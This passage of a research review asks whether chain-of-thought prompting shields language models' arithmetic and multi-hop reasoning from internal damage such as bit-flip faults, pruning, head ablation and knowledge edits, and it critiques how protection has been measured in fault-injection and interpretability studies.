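# Does chain-of-thought prompting protect language models' arithmetic and multi-step reasoning from internal interventions?

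## The question and how protection is measured

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer, instead of answering at once. An internal intervention changes the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text), rather than its prompt or the text it has written. Researchers intervene to find out which parts of a model do what, to make models smaller, to correct stored facts, and to see how well models tolerate failing hardware. Afterwards they measure what the model can still do.

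The question is whether an intervention reduces a model's performance less when the model writes out its steps than when it answers immediately. Few experiments test this directly, because doing so requires testing the same model with both ways of answering, before and after the same intervention.

### One problem and one question, each answered twice

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a short problem from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic. Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the task is to find how many she sold altogether. A model can output just the answer, 72, or it can first write out the steps, 48 / 2 = 24 for May and 48 + 24 = 72 in total, and then state the answer.

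The factual example is the question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", from *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), which requires no calculation. The direct answer is Hifikepunye Pohamba. With written steps, the model first names the first president, Sam Nujoma, and then his successor. This is a two-hop question because it chains two facts, and "multi-hop" covers any question that chains two or more.

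In the written versions, the number 24 and the name Nujoma become part of the text, where the model can read them again. A model that answers directly must hold any such intermediate result in its activations.

### The 2022 result

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They placed eight examples before each arithmetic question. In the standard prompt, each example gave a question and its answer, and the chain-of-thought prompt added the reasoning in between. On GSM8K, writing out the steps instead of answering directly raised accuracy from 17.9% to 56.9% for the largest version of Google's PaLM (540 billion parameters) and from 15.6% to 46.9% for GPT-3 (175 billion parameters).

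Small models of that generation did not benefit from chain-of-thought prompting. The score of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, and Wei and colleagues found that small models tended to write fluent but illogical steps. The gain also depended on the type of problem. On a set of problems that needed only a single operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without chain-of-thought prompting.

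To find out which features of the steps mattered, the team varied the prompt for another Google model, LaMDA, which scored 6.5% when answering directly and 14.3% with written steps. Prompting for only an equation before the answer gave 5.4%, a row of dots as long as the equation gave 6.4%, and reasoning placed after the answer gave 6.1%. So on GSM8K the benefit came from steps in ordinary language that preceded the answer. The paper calls this an ablation study, but the team removed parts of the prompt and did not test a damaged model.

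Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had already reported a gap of the same kind. A 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of GSM8K problems when trained to write full solutions and 5.2% when trained to output only the final answer. However, the two scores come from different sets of weights, and the version that wrote solutions had a calculator. Comparing two prompts on one model is a better starting point for studying damage, because researchers can then apply the same intervention to the same weights in both conditions.

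### Inside a transformer

The language models in these experiments are transformers, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the standard design in the GPT, Gemini and Claude models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. It adds each new token to the text and computes the next one from the whole text so far.

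For every token in the text, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two kinds of component in each layer. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head reads the streams of the current token and all earlier ones, weights some more than others, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The feed-forward block, or MLP, handles each position separately. Researchers have compared it to a key-value memory, in which a pattern in the stream (the key) retrieves stored content (the value). After the last layer, the model turns the final state of the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

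Heads and MLP blocks add to the stream, so its final state is the sum of everything the components have contributed. Setting one head's output to zero directly removes only that head's term, but later layers then read a changed stream and may respond differently. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes this stream as the only channel within the model through which components communicate across layers and positions. Written steps add another route, because the model can use text from earlier computations in later ones, and that text can carry errors as easily as correct results.

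The interventions fall into five groups:

- Random faults, such as a flipped bit in a memory chip, which corrupt a weight or an activation that nobody chose.
- Weight edits, which deliberately change the numbers a model uses to calculate, or store them at lower precision.
- Pruning, which permanently removes weights, attention heads or whole layers.
- Head ablation, which switches off an attention head by setting its output to zero, to an average, or to the value it had on another input.
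- Knowledge edits, which change selected weights, usually in the MLP blocks, in order to replace one stored fact with another.

Some of these interventions act during only one computation (transient), and others act on every token the model generates (persistent). A direct answer may be a single token long, while a written solution can run to dozens, so a persistent intervention has many more chances to cause errors when the model writes out its steps.

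### The four benchmarks

GSM8K contains about 8,500 word problems written by people, of which Cobbe and colleagues set aside 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Cobbe and colleagues think a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. The answers are numbers and the problems are not multiple choice, so lucky guesses are rare.

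MMLU tests knowledge with 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). In the original procedure, the model writes nothing, and the experimenters take as its answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) uses scores from the same four-option format, with five example questions in the prompt. An MMLU score is therefore a direct-answer score unless a study reports using a different procedure.

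MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. Trivedi and colleagues built them by joining single questions and filtered out pairs in which a model could answer the later question without the answer to the earlier one. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, a few of which contain the needed facts while the rest are distractors. The test is therefore open-book, since the model has to find and connect facts in the prompt but doesn't need to have them stored in its weights. MuSiQue doesn't require models to write out their steps. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, models answer directly from the paragraphs.

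*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is a closed-book benchmark that tests whether a knowledge edit carries over to the facts that depend on it. If an edit changes the British Prime Minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model should also change its answer about who is married to the British Prime Minister. The questions have two to four hops and use only facts that GPT-J could recall individually before any edit. Each question has three phrasings and counts as correct if the model gets any one of them right, which raises every score somewhat. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses part of the same benchmark and scores the edited hop, the unedited hop and the whole two-hop question separately.

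MQuAKE also differs from the other three in that its correct answers change with the edit, whereas the answer to Natalia's problem in GSM8K is 72 whatever happens to the model. A low MQuAKE score after an edit can therefore mean that the edit failed to spread rather than that the model lost an ability.

### Four scores and two measures

A full test of protection needs four accuracies:

| | Intact model | Damaged model |
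|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | D | D′ |
| Written steps | W | W′ |

The first way to compare the two rows is to subtract the losses:

Absolute protection = (D − D′) − (W − W′)

The second compares retention, which is accuracy after the intervention divided by accuracy before it:

Relative protection = W′/W − D′/D

On both measures a positive number means that the intervention cost less with written steps.

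Absolute and relative protection can disagree. Suppose that damage lowers a model's direct accuracy from 20% to 10% and its accuracy with written steps from 80% to 60%. Direct answering loses 10 points and written steps lose 20, so absolute protection is −10 points. Direct answering keeps half of its original accuracy and written steps keep three quarters, so relative protection is +25 percentage points. A researcher could therefore report either that written steps made the damage worse or that they softened it, depending on the measure.

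The two measures disagree here because the starting scores differ. Absolute protection equals (W′ − D′) − (W − D), the lead of written steps after the damage minus their lead before it. In the example, that lead shrinks from 60 points to 50. Relative protection is positive whenever the ratio of the written-steps score to the direct score grows, and here it grows from 4 (80/20) to 6 (60/10). If D and W are equal before the damage, the two measures always have the same sign.

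On GSM8K, the intact model's direct and written scores are often far apart. The largest PaLM scores 17.9% when answering directly and 56.9% with written steps. If an intervention wiped out its direct answers, the direct score would fall by 17.9 points, so absolute protection could be positive only if the written score stayed above 39.0%. That is a demanding threshold for a model that has lost all its direct ability. Absolute protection is the stricter test whenever written steps help the intact model and the damage lowers the direct score. Any result that passes it will also show positive relative protection, but the reverse does not hold. A very low D also makes retention unreliable, because a score near zero has little room to fall (a floor effect) and a few more or fewer correct answers can change the ratio substantially.

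Which measure to use depends on what the reader wants to know. The drop in points shows how many more questions a damaged model will get wrong, while the ratio shows how much of an ability survives. Anyone reporting a finding that holds on only one measure should say which one.

Both measures are also noisier than the scores used to calculate them. With 1,000 test questions, each score in the invented example has a standard error of about 0.9 to 1.5 points. Absolute protection combines all four scores, so its standard error would be about 2.5 points if their errors were independent. Using the same questions in every cell usually reduces this, but a difference of two or three points on a test of that size is still weak evidence.

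### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Written steps raise accuracy if W is greater than D. Wei and colleagues found this for large models on GSM8K, but their result does not show whether written steps protect a model from damage.

A different claim is that a damaged model still does better with written steps than without them (W′ > D′). This may be all that the owner of a damaged model needs to know, but it doesn't establish protection, because the lead may be left over from before the damage. In the invented example, the damaged model scores 60% with written steps and 10% without them, but this lead is smaller than it was before the damage.

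Only one of the three claims concerns protection: that written steps reduce the loss caused by damage. Testing it requires all four scores. A study that tests only the damaged model, under both prompts, lacks the undamaged scores D and W. A study that tests only written steps, before and after damage, can show a small loss but not whether the loss would have been larger with direct answering.

Written steps could protect a model from an intervention even if they don't help the intact model. Before any edit, Zhong and colleagues measured GPT-J's accuracy on MQuAKE at 40.5% with direct answers and 39.5% with written steps. Written steps gave no advantage there, but they could still have reduced the effect of an intervention.

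### Correcting for guesses

On a test with four options a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, so retention computed from raw scores makes damage look milder than it is. The usual correction assumes that a model knows the answer to some share s of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. If c is the chance of a lucky guess, its accuracy A is s + (1 − s)c, and solving for s gives

s = (A − c) / (1 − c)

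When c is the same in all four cells, the correction multiplies every difference by the same positive factor, so absolute protection changes in size but keeps its sign. Relative protection can change sign. In another invented example, a four-option test with c at 25%, direct accuracy falls from 40% to 34% and written accuracy from 70% to 55%. Raw retention is 85% for direct answers and 79% for written steps. After the correction, it is 60% and 67%, so relative protection changes from negative to positive.

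The formula assumes that a model will choose an option even when it cannot work out the answer. This holds in the direct MMLU procedure, because the experimenters take the most probable letter as the answer. It can fail when the model writes out its steps, because the final letter then has to be extracted from a long text. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) ran MMLU with written steps and extracted answers under both a strict and a flexible rule. Under a strict rule, a damaged model that reasons correctly but garbles its last line is marked wrong.

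The 2022 results include scores below chance. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options each (20% by chance), the smallest LaMDA model scored 23.5% with direct answers and 8.3% with written steps. Wei and colleagues observed that small models often repeated themselves or never reached an answer that could be scored. Correcting 8.3% for guessing gives a negative share of known answers, which is meaningless. If a damaged model failed in the same way, the number of missing answers would be more informative than a corrected score.

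## How written steps can contain an internal error or spread it

A model produces each token with one forward pass, a single run through all its layers, so writing out the steps spreads the work over many passes. This could reduce the harm from internal damage, because each pass has less to do, small disturbances may not change which token the model picks, and later steps may correct earlier mistakes. It could also increase the harm, because more passes run through the damaged part, a wrong step becomes input to the next one, and the model must keep finding the right numbers in its own earlier text.

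### Less work for each pass

Once a model has written the 24 in Natalia's problem, a later pass only has to find that number and add it to 48. Without written steps, the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can complete in one pass. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to combine sequences of rotations drawn from a set of 60, where the order matters and each result depends on the one before. Without written steps, a two-layer model kept track of the running result for about 8 rotations, a four-layer model for about 30 and an eight-layer model for about 110. Four-layer models that wrote down every running result solved every length tested, up to 128. He and colleagues trained each model at its own depth instead of removing layers from a trained one, so the results show how depth limits computation without written steps, but don't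 measure the effect of damaging a trained model.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found a similar advantage in an ordinary language model. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" The model scored 77.8% when it had to answer at once and 99.5% when it wrote the value of B first.

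Kudo and colleagues also tested where the model gets an intermediate value when it needs it again. They used activation patching, which replaces activations at one place in the text with those from a different problem and checks whether the output changes to match. When Qwen2.5-7B was about to write the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", patching the line "B = 5" changed the output, but patching the earlier line "B = 2 + 3" had little effect. They infer that the model gets the value from the written result and does not recalculate it. Damage to the model after it has written that line leaves the 5 in the text, but can still stop the model from using it.

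In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country in which a certain city lies, and the model answered without writing the country's name. Replacing the part of the activations that encodes the country with the corresponding part from another prompt switched the answer 79 percentage points more often than replacing a random part did. An intervention that corrupts the internal representation of the country would spoil a direct answer, but a model that had already written the country's name could still use it. Damage to the model's recall of the country would harm both direct and step-by-step answers.

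### Token choice as a noise filter

Before choosing a token, the model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. If it always picks the candidate with the highest score, a disturbance that leaves the same candidate on top does not change the text. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, prove that if the top candidate stays the same at every step, the chain ends exactly as it would have without the disturbance. The first token is the same, so the model starts from the same text when it chooses the second token and picks the same one again, and so on to the end.

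The theorem follows almost directly from its premise that no disturbance ever changes a choice. In practice, the protection depends on how large a disturbance the filter can absorb before the choice changes. If the top candidate has probability p, its logit exceeds the runner-up's by at least log(p / (1 − p)), which is about 4.6 at p = 0.99 but only 0.4 at p = 0.6. The filter can therefore be relied on to absorb larger disturbances when the model is more confident. It is weaker if the model samples its tokens at random, because any shift in the probabilities can then change the outcome.

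Zou and colleagues contrast this with a latent chain of thought, in which a model feeds a vector of activations into the next step without turning it into a word, so no rounding removes the noise. If each step multiplies the existing error by a factor L and adds new noise, the expected squared error after M steps is (1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²) times that of a single step. After six steps, that ratio is 3.8 for L = 0.9 and about 10 for L = 1.1.

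They tested the idea on GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, using 330 GSM8K problems. One version wrote an explicit chain and the other used six latent steps. They added Gaussian noise of increasing strength and recorded what share of its original accuracy each version kept. The explicit chain's accuracy stayed flat up to a threshold and then fell sharply, while the latent chain lost accuracy steadily from the weakest noise onwards.

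However, the noise entered the two versions at different places. In the explicit chain, Zou and colleagues added it to the last hidden state, just before the model computes its logits. Attention carries information from earlier tokens only within the layers, so this state doesn't reach later tokens directly. The noise could do harm only by changing which token the model chose, so a flat stretch in the results was almost guaranteed. In the latent chain, they added the noise to the vector that the next step receives.

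Most internal interventions act inside the layers. A broken attention head in the middle of a model changes the activations that later tokens read, even if all the text so far is correct. Choosing a token does not remove this disturbance. A fairer comparison would disturb the same middle layer with explicit and latent chains, and measuring protection would also require a direct-answer condition. Zou and colleagues report GSM8K scores of 42.9% with an explicit chain, 34.1% with a latent chain and 16.5% with no chain, but they added noise only to the first two.

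A model can also lose correct information when it chooses the next token. Kudo and colleagues examined wrong solutions from Llama 3.2-3B with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a value from a model's activations. The probe had often predicted the correct value shortly before the model wrote a wrong digit, after which the text contained only the wrong value.

### A bound on disturbed inputs

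Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, ask a neighbouring question: if someone changes the prompt slightly, how far does the output move after K steps of reasoning? In their model each step takes the previous state and the original question and produces a new state. A difference in the previous state carries over by at most a factor γ (less than 1), and a difference in the question adds at most C times its own size at every step. The output then moves by at most

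(Aγ^K + C(1 − γ^K) / (1 − γ)) × the size of the change in the prompt

where A is the largest movement after the first step, relative to the change in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues conclude that longer chains reduce the effect of a disturbed prompt but never remove it. Their upper limit on the effect stays above zero, approaching C / (1 − γ) as K grows, which allows for a lasting effect but does not prove one. It is harder to derive the reduction from the formula. The limit falls with K only if A is larger than C / (1 − γ), but under the paper's definition of the first step, A cannot exceed C. With C = 1, γ = 0.5 and A = 1, for example, the limit rises from 1.5 after one step towards 2. Support for the reduction therefore has to come from their experiments, which varied the prompts given to four language models and which they report as agreeing with the theory.

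Wang and colleagues' bound covers changes to the question, with the model's weights held fixed. Damaged weights change how the model produces every step, so each step adds a new error. If that error is at most e, the same reasoning limits the total after K steps to e(1 − γ^K) / (1 − γ), which grows with each step and levels off at e / (1 − γ). Their analysis also treats each step as a continuous vector, as in a latent chain, so it ignores how choosing a token can filter out errors.

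### When an early error feeds later steps

Small errors compound over multiple steps. Suppose a solution has n steps, each correct with probability q, and the answer is right only if every step is. Accuracy is then q^n. With five steps and q = 0.98, the model solves 90% of problems. If damage lowers q to 0.90, it solves 59%, so a loss of 8 points per step becomes a loss of 31 points in the final score.

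Now suppose that later steps repair half of the damaged model's errors. Its effective q is then 0.95 and its accuracy 77%. The intact model could presumably repair half of its errors too, which would raise its score from 90% to 95%. The damage would then lower accuracy by 18 points, still much less than the 31 points lost without repair.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that all steps are equally hard. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. A damaged component may fail repeatedly on the same kind of calculation, so that errors cluster in certain problems. Accuracy is then higher than q^n for the same q.

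Results from Kudo and colleagues show that assuming equal accuracy at every step can produce predictions that are far too high. Llama 3.2-3B got 99.75% of two-step problems entirely right when the equations came in the order needed to solve them, and 93.15% when they came in reverse. The second figure implies a per-step accuracy of q = 0.965, which predicts 90% for three steps, but the model scored 38.45% on three-step problems in reverse order.

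The formula alone also doesn't predict that written steps protect the model. A direct answer can be treated as n silent steps, each correct with probability r. If damage reduces q and r by the same proportion, both ways of answering keep the same share of their accuracy, so relative protection is zero. For example, if n is 5, q falls from 0.98 to 0.90 and r falls from 0.80 to 0.735, accuracy falls from 90% to 59% with written steps and from 33% to 21% with direct answers. Each keeps 65% of its original accuracy, but written steps lose about 20 percentage points more. Written steps give relative protection only if damage reduces q by a smaller proportion than r.

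Longer solutions also give a persistent intervention more chances to cause an error. If it gave every token a 0.5% chance of a fatal error, a one-token answer would avoid such errors 99.5% of the time and a 100-token solution only 61% of the time. These figures exaggerate the risk, since many tokens in a solution are connecting words that can change without affecting the result. A transient fault, such as a bit that flips during a single pass, may well affect one of those words.

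At each step, the model also has to retrieve the right value from a growing text. In Qwen2.5-7B, Kudo and colleagues found that patching usually changed an output only when applied to the most recent line stating the necessary information. A model can therefore calculate correctly and still fail if an intervention damages its retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy relevant information from earlier text.

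### Does the answer come from the chain?

Written steps can limit or spread an internal error only if the model uses them to reach its answer. If it computed the answer beforehand and did not use the steps, corrupting them would not change the answer, and they could not protect it.

Kudo and colleagues tested whether nine models compute their answers before they begin the chain of thought. On two-step problems in reverse order, probes predicted the final answer with 18% to 26% accuracy before the chain began and 93% to 100% once it was under way. Patching activations in the chain changed the final answer, whereas patching those in the question had only a limited effect. They conclude that the models compute their answers while writing the chain.

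Merin shows that the probes are weaker evidence than they appear. A digit copied from the question was demonstrably present in the activations, yet a probe reading one prompt at a time identified it at most 52% of the time, even after training on 45,000 questions. A probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that a value is absent, and its success may come from detecting the numbers in the question rather than a computed result.

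Merin then retested the claim by replacing all activations at the positions between the intermediate equation and the token just before a direct answer. If the model had been carrying the intermediate value through those positions, the answer should have changed accordingly. It did in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced the activations at one of the original numbers. This fits Kudo and colleagues' conclusion about direct answers, although the test does not rule out a weak early trace of the final answer. Merin's method was inconclusive for written chains.

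A model can base its answer on only a small part of its chain of thought. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) studied how three small instruction-tuned models get from a finished chain to a final answer on GSM8K. When the models wrote freely, their answer matched the last number in the chain in 96% to 97% of cases. When the answer was wrong, it still matched in 91% to 96% of cases.

To see whether the models were simply copying, Liu edited chains for problems that they had solved and had them state only the answer:

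| Accuracy after reading | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps with a wrong last number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| No steps | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

A wrong last number did more harm than a missing one. Qwen could often finish the calculation from the earlier steps alone, but it usually repeated a wrong number placed at the end. It copied an inserted number 89% of the time after wording such as "the answer is" and 21% of the time when Liu presented the number as a note.

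These results do not conflict with those of Kudo and colleagues, because Liu tested only how the model reads the answer off the chain, not how it produces the chain. Together, the two studies suggest that the model calculates while it writes the chain and that the last stage is little more than copying. Copying needs no arithmetic, so it could still work in a model whose calculation is damaged, but it also passes on any wrong number that the damaged steps have produced.

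Larger models copied inserted wrong numbers less often. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 9.5% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 4.5% to 32%, depending on how Liu chose the number. Their final stage may catch some errors that smaller models miss. Liu tested only two models of this size and did not damage either one, so it is unknown whether this ability would survive an internal intervention.

To measure how much accuracy models keep without their chain of thought, He et al. let them finish reasoning, replaced the whole chain with filler text and forced an immediate answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, four open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost 52 to 60 percentage points, which left their accuracy at 13% to 33%. The largest, Qwen3-32B, lost 82 points on the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder competition.

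The theory of He and colleagues explains why such losses can be unavoidable. Some tasks require a number of dependent steps that grows with the length of the input, while a single pass has a fixed number of layers. When the input is long enough, any transformer needs the content of its chain for such tasks, however it was trained. On the rotation task, accuracy without the chain fell from 100% to about 1.7%, which is chance. The theory sets no such limit for GSM8K, where problems take two to eight steps, and they do not know the limit for MATH-500 or AIME.

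These losses come from edits to the text, with the weights unchanged, so they don't measure damage to a model. They do show how much accuracy a model could lose if an internal intervention ruined its chain of thought. A model that gains 50 or 80 points from its written steps can lose that entire gain, whereas it has far less accuracy to lose when it answers directly.

The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs. When He and colleagues cut Qwen3-32B's chains on AIME 2024 to the first 25%, 50% or 75%, accuracy was 13%, 33% and 60%. The shortened chains already stated the answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. A fault that occurs after the answer is written should therefore reduce accuracy much less than an earlier one, provided the model can still copy the answer.

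### Self-repair within a single pass

A model may also withstand damage without written steps. In self-repair, later layers compensate for an ablated attention head during the same forward pass. Suppose a head that normally adds 3 units to the logit of the correct answer is zeroed. If a later head responds to the changed residual stream by adding 2 units more than before, the logit falls by only 1 instead of 3, and the answer may stay the same.

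When an intervention removes one attention head's contribution, the rest of the model can compensate, though often incompletely. Some heads act as backups that contribute more when another head's signal is missing. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before passing it to later components, so removing one contribution can increase the effect of the others.

Self-repair works whether a model answers directly or writes out steps, because every token comes from a forward pass. If an ablated model still solves most problems with written steps, the chain may have contributed nothing, and the only way to find out is to test the same ablation with direct answers. In the q^n calculation, self-repair that raises per-step accuracy q from 0.90 to 0.95 raises accuracy on five-step problems from 59% to 77%. A chain that corrected half of its errors would produce the same increase.

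Liu's ablations show that a model can often still copy the answer from written steps after losing several attention heads. With a finished chain in the prompt, zeroing five heads selected for their focus on the answer lowered Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 99% to 79%, while zeroing any single head had no effect. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy did not drop when Liu zeroed five heads, and it collapsed only after Liu zeroed more than a dozen. Self-repair could explain this, but so could redundancy, in which several heads do the same job all along. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to check whether later heads change their output after the ablation.

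## Random hardware faults and corrupted reasoning steps

Research on hardware faults offers one of the few direct tests of whether chain-of-thought prompting protects a model. Radiation or low voltage can cause a soft error, which flips a bit in a chip from 0 to 1 or the reverse without damaging the chip. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, simulated soft errors in two models as they solved GSM8K problems, either by writing out steps or by answering directly. Both models kept more of their accuracy when they wrote out steps.

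### The fault-injection experiment

Computational faults flipped, during a single forward pass, one or two bits in a number the model had just calculated. Memory faults flipped two bits in a stored weight, which then stayed wrong until the answer was complete. Sun and colleagues left out single-bit memory faults because error-correcting hardware repairs them. A wrong weight affects every token the model processes, whereas a wrong activation at first affects only one, and the normalisation that follows often shrinks the error.

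Sun and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B on 100 problems from tinyBenchmarks, a collection of reduced test sets. They ran each problem 1,000 times, injecting one fault per run at a random place in the model's linear layers. The models always chose the most probable token, so any change in the output came from the fault.

Both models write out steps by default when solving mathematical problems. To suppress this, Sun and colleagues used the instruction "Solve the following math problem, but output only the final numerical answer". They reported normalised accuracy, which is the same as retention.

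With written steps, retention was around 1.0 under computational faults and around 0.9 under memory faults. In the paper's main results, which also use the default written steps, memory faults caused losses of 13.09% for Qwen and 9.36% for Falcon, equivalent to retention of 0.87 and 0.91. Direct answers had lower retention under both kinds of fault, but the paper shows the size of the difference only in a bar chart, and its text gives no error margins for the comparison.

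The chart's axis runs from 0.8 to 1.0, so direct answers presumably kept at least 80% of their accuracy. If so, the relative protection from chain-of-thought prompting is at most about 20 percentage points under computational faults. Under memory faults, it is at most 7 points for Qwen and 11 for Falcon.

### Timing, exposure and the missing baseline

In the written condition, computational faults occurred only while the model was generating its reasoning, whereas in the direct condition they occurred during the answer itself. This difference in timing could account for part of the written condition's advantage.

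The main GSM8K experiment, in which a computational fault could occur during any generated token, suggests that sparing the final answer made little difference. The average loss on GSM8K was about 3.85%, nearly all of it from the two memory-fault results. If 3.85% is a plain average over two models and three fault types, the computational faults caused an average loss of only about 0.2%. Few random faults hit the final answer because it is a small part of a written solution.

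A harder problem is that every run had exactly one fault, however long the output. Writing out a solution keeps the hardware busy for longer than answering directly, so at a constant fault rate more faults would occur. With ten times as many faults, a loss of 0.2% per fault would become about 2% per problem. That might still be less than the loss with direct answers, but checking this requires the exact values plotted in the bar chart.

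Timing matters less for memory faults because the wrong weight was present throughout in both conditions. The comparison does depend on whether the loss is measured relative to original accuracy or in percentage points. Qwen lost 13.09% of its accuracy with written steps and presumably no more than 20% of its accuracy when answering directly. It could then have lost fewer percentage points with written steps only if its direct accuracy before the damage was at least 65% of its written accuracy. For Falcon the threshold is 47%.

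Sun and colleagues do not report the fault-free accuracy of direct answers, so it is unclear whether either model met its threshold. In the 2022 results for the largest PaLM, accuracy with direct answers was 31% of accuracy with written steps. If Qwen scored 90% with written steps and 30% without them, for example, memory faults would lower its accuracy by about 12 points with written steps and at most 6 with direct answers, so absolute protection would be negative even though relative protection was positive.

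Much of the harm from memory faults may come from flips in the highest exponent bit. In the original Qwen model's 16-bit format, such a flip can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. Two random flips include this bit 12.5% of the time, which is close to Qwen's loss of 13.09%. Flips in the highest two bits also caused most of the outputs made up of repeated or meaningless tokens. These outputs contain no sensible chain of thought to repair, so chain-of-thought prompting can only protect against milder faults.

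Results for compressed versions of Qwen fit this explanation. Their weights are 4-bit or 8-bit integers, so a memory fault cannot change them as much, and the models kept nearly all their accuracy under such faults on four multiple-choice tests.

### Why GSM8K still suffers more than multiple-choice tests

Sun and colleagues also found that faults did more harm on tasks where the model generates text, with an average loss of 3.2%, compared with 1.65% on multiple-choice tests. GSM8K was the most vulnerable task. These results compare different tasks, so they don't contradict the benefit of written steps, which is tested by comparing two ways of answering the same problems.

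On the multiple-choice tests, where the model writes nothing, a fault changes the result only if it makes another option score higher than the one the model would have chosen. On GSM8K, the model has to produce an exact number after several dependent calculations. Sun and colleagues show a solution in which a fault changed a plus sign to a minus sign and the error carried through to the answer. GSM8K can therefore be more vulnerable to faults than the multiple-choice tests, even if chain-of-thought answers to its problems are less vulnerable than direct answers.

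Guessing also makes the multiple-choice losses look smaller. Suppose a model scores 65% on a four-option test and loses 1.65% of that score. The usual correction for guessing raises the loss to about 2.7%, which removes most of the gap to 3.2%. The correction would be larger for WinoGrande, where each question has two options.

### Fault studies from 2026

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected single-bit faults at different stages of an answer. Their study shows when faults do harm, but it doesn't measure whether written steps protect against them, because every GSM8K test used written steps.

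Huang and colleagues came close to comparing written solutions with direct answers when they placed computational faults in the pass that produces the first output token. On multiple-choice and yes/no questions, that token is usually the whole answer. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, these faults lowered accuracy from 84.00% to 79.35% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but only from 83.03% to 82.90% on GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution. However, the two benchmarks differ in their questions as well as their answer format. Long output alone also does not protect a model, since Phi's score on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, fell from 54.27% to 50.00%.

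Memory faults did more harm when they began early. On GSM8K, Phi's accuracy was 80.72% when the weight was corrupted while the model read the prompt, and 82.54% when it was corrupted at a random later step. The second figure probably understates the harm from late faults, since Huang and colleagues point out that some may have occurred after the useful part of the output.

Huang and colleagues also took one GSM8K problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth step from the 4th to the 64th. At most steps the model still answered correctly almost every time, but at two steps accuracy fell by up to 10%. They suggest that these two steps produced tokens important to the calculation, such as numbers, while ordinary connecting words mattered little. They saw the same pattern in other problems. If this holds generally, a random transient fault usually hits a token that the solution doesn't depend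 on.

Huang and colleagues warn that faults have little measurable effect when the model already performs badly without them. They saw this on multilingual questions where accuracy was close to guessing. The same floor effect could distort a test of direct answers on GSM8K if the model's fault-free accuracy is low.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits inside individual instructions on a graphics processor, so they could count crashes as well as wrong answers. Across six models with up to 3.2 billion parameters, the average share of abnormal runs rose from 21.7% with one fault to 85.6% with eight, and crashes made up most of the increase. A crash ends the run whether or not the model is writing out steps, although a longer run leaves more time for a crash to occur.

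Unlike Sun and colleagues, Chai and colleagues found performance on GSM8K fairly robust to faults. Some models still answered correctly in about 60% of runs after eight faults, whereas results on language modelling and summarisation fell much further. But they used only one problem or passage from each dataset, and for GSM8K they chose a problem that the model reliably solved, so a different problem could change their ranking of tasks. They also did not compare written steps with direct answers.

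Models trained to reason at length can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the weights of three such models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and tested them on AIME 2024 (*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*). At low error rates, most of the wrong outputs were fluent but had faulty logic. As the rate rose, some outputs switched language or stopped early, and at high rates the models produced mostly malformed tokens.

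At one flip per trillion bits, a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 0.1 flipped bits on average, so about nine runs in ten contain no fault. Some of the faulty logic at that rate may therefore be the model's ordinary mistakes on a hard test. At 100 times that rate, the average is about 11 flips. This experiment had no direct-answer condition either.

### Can a model recover from a wrong step?

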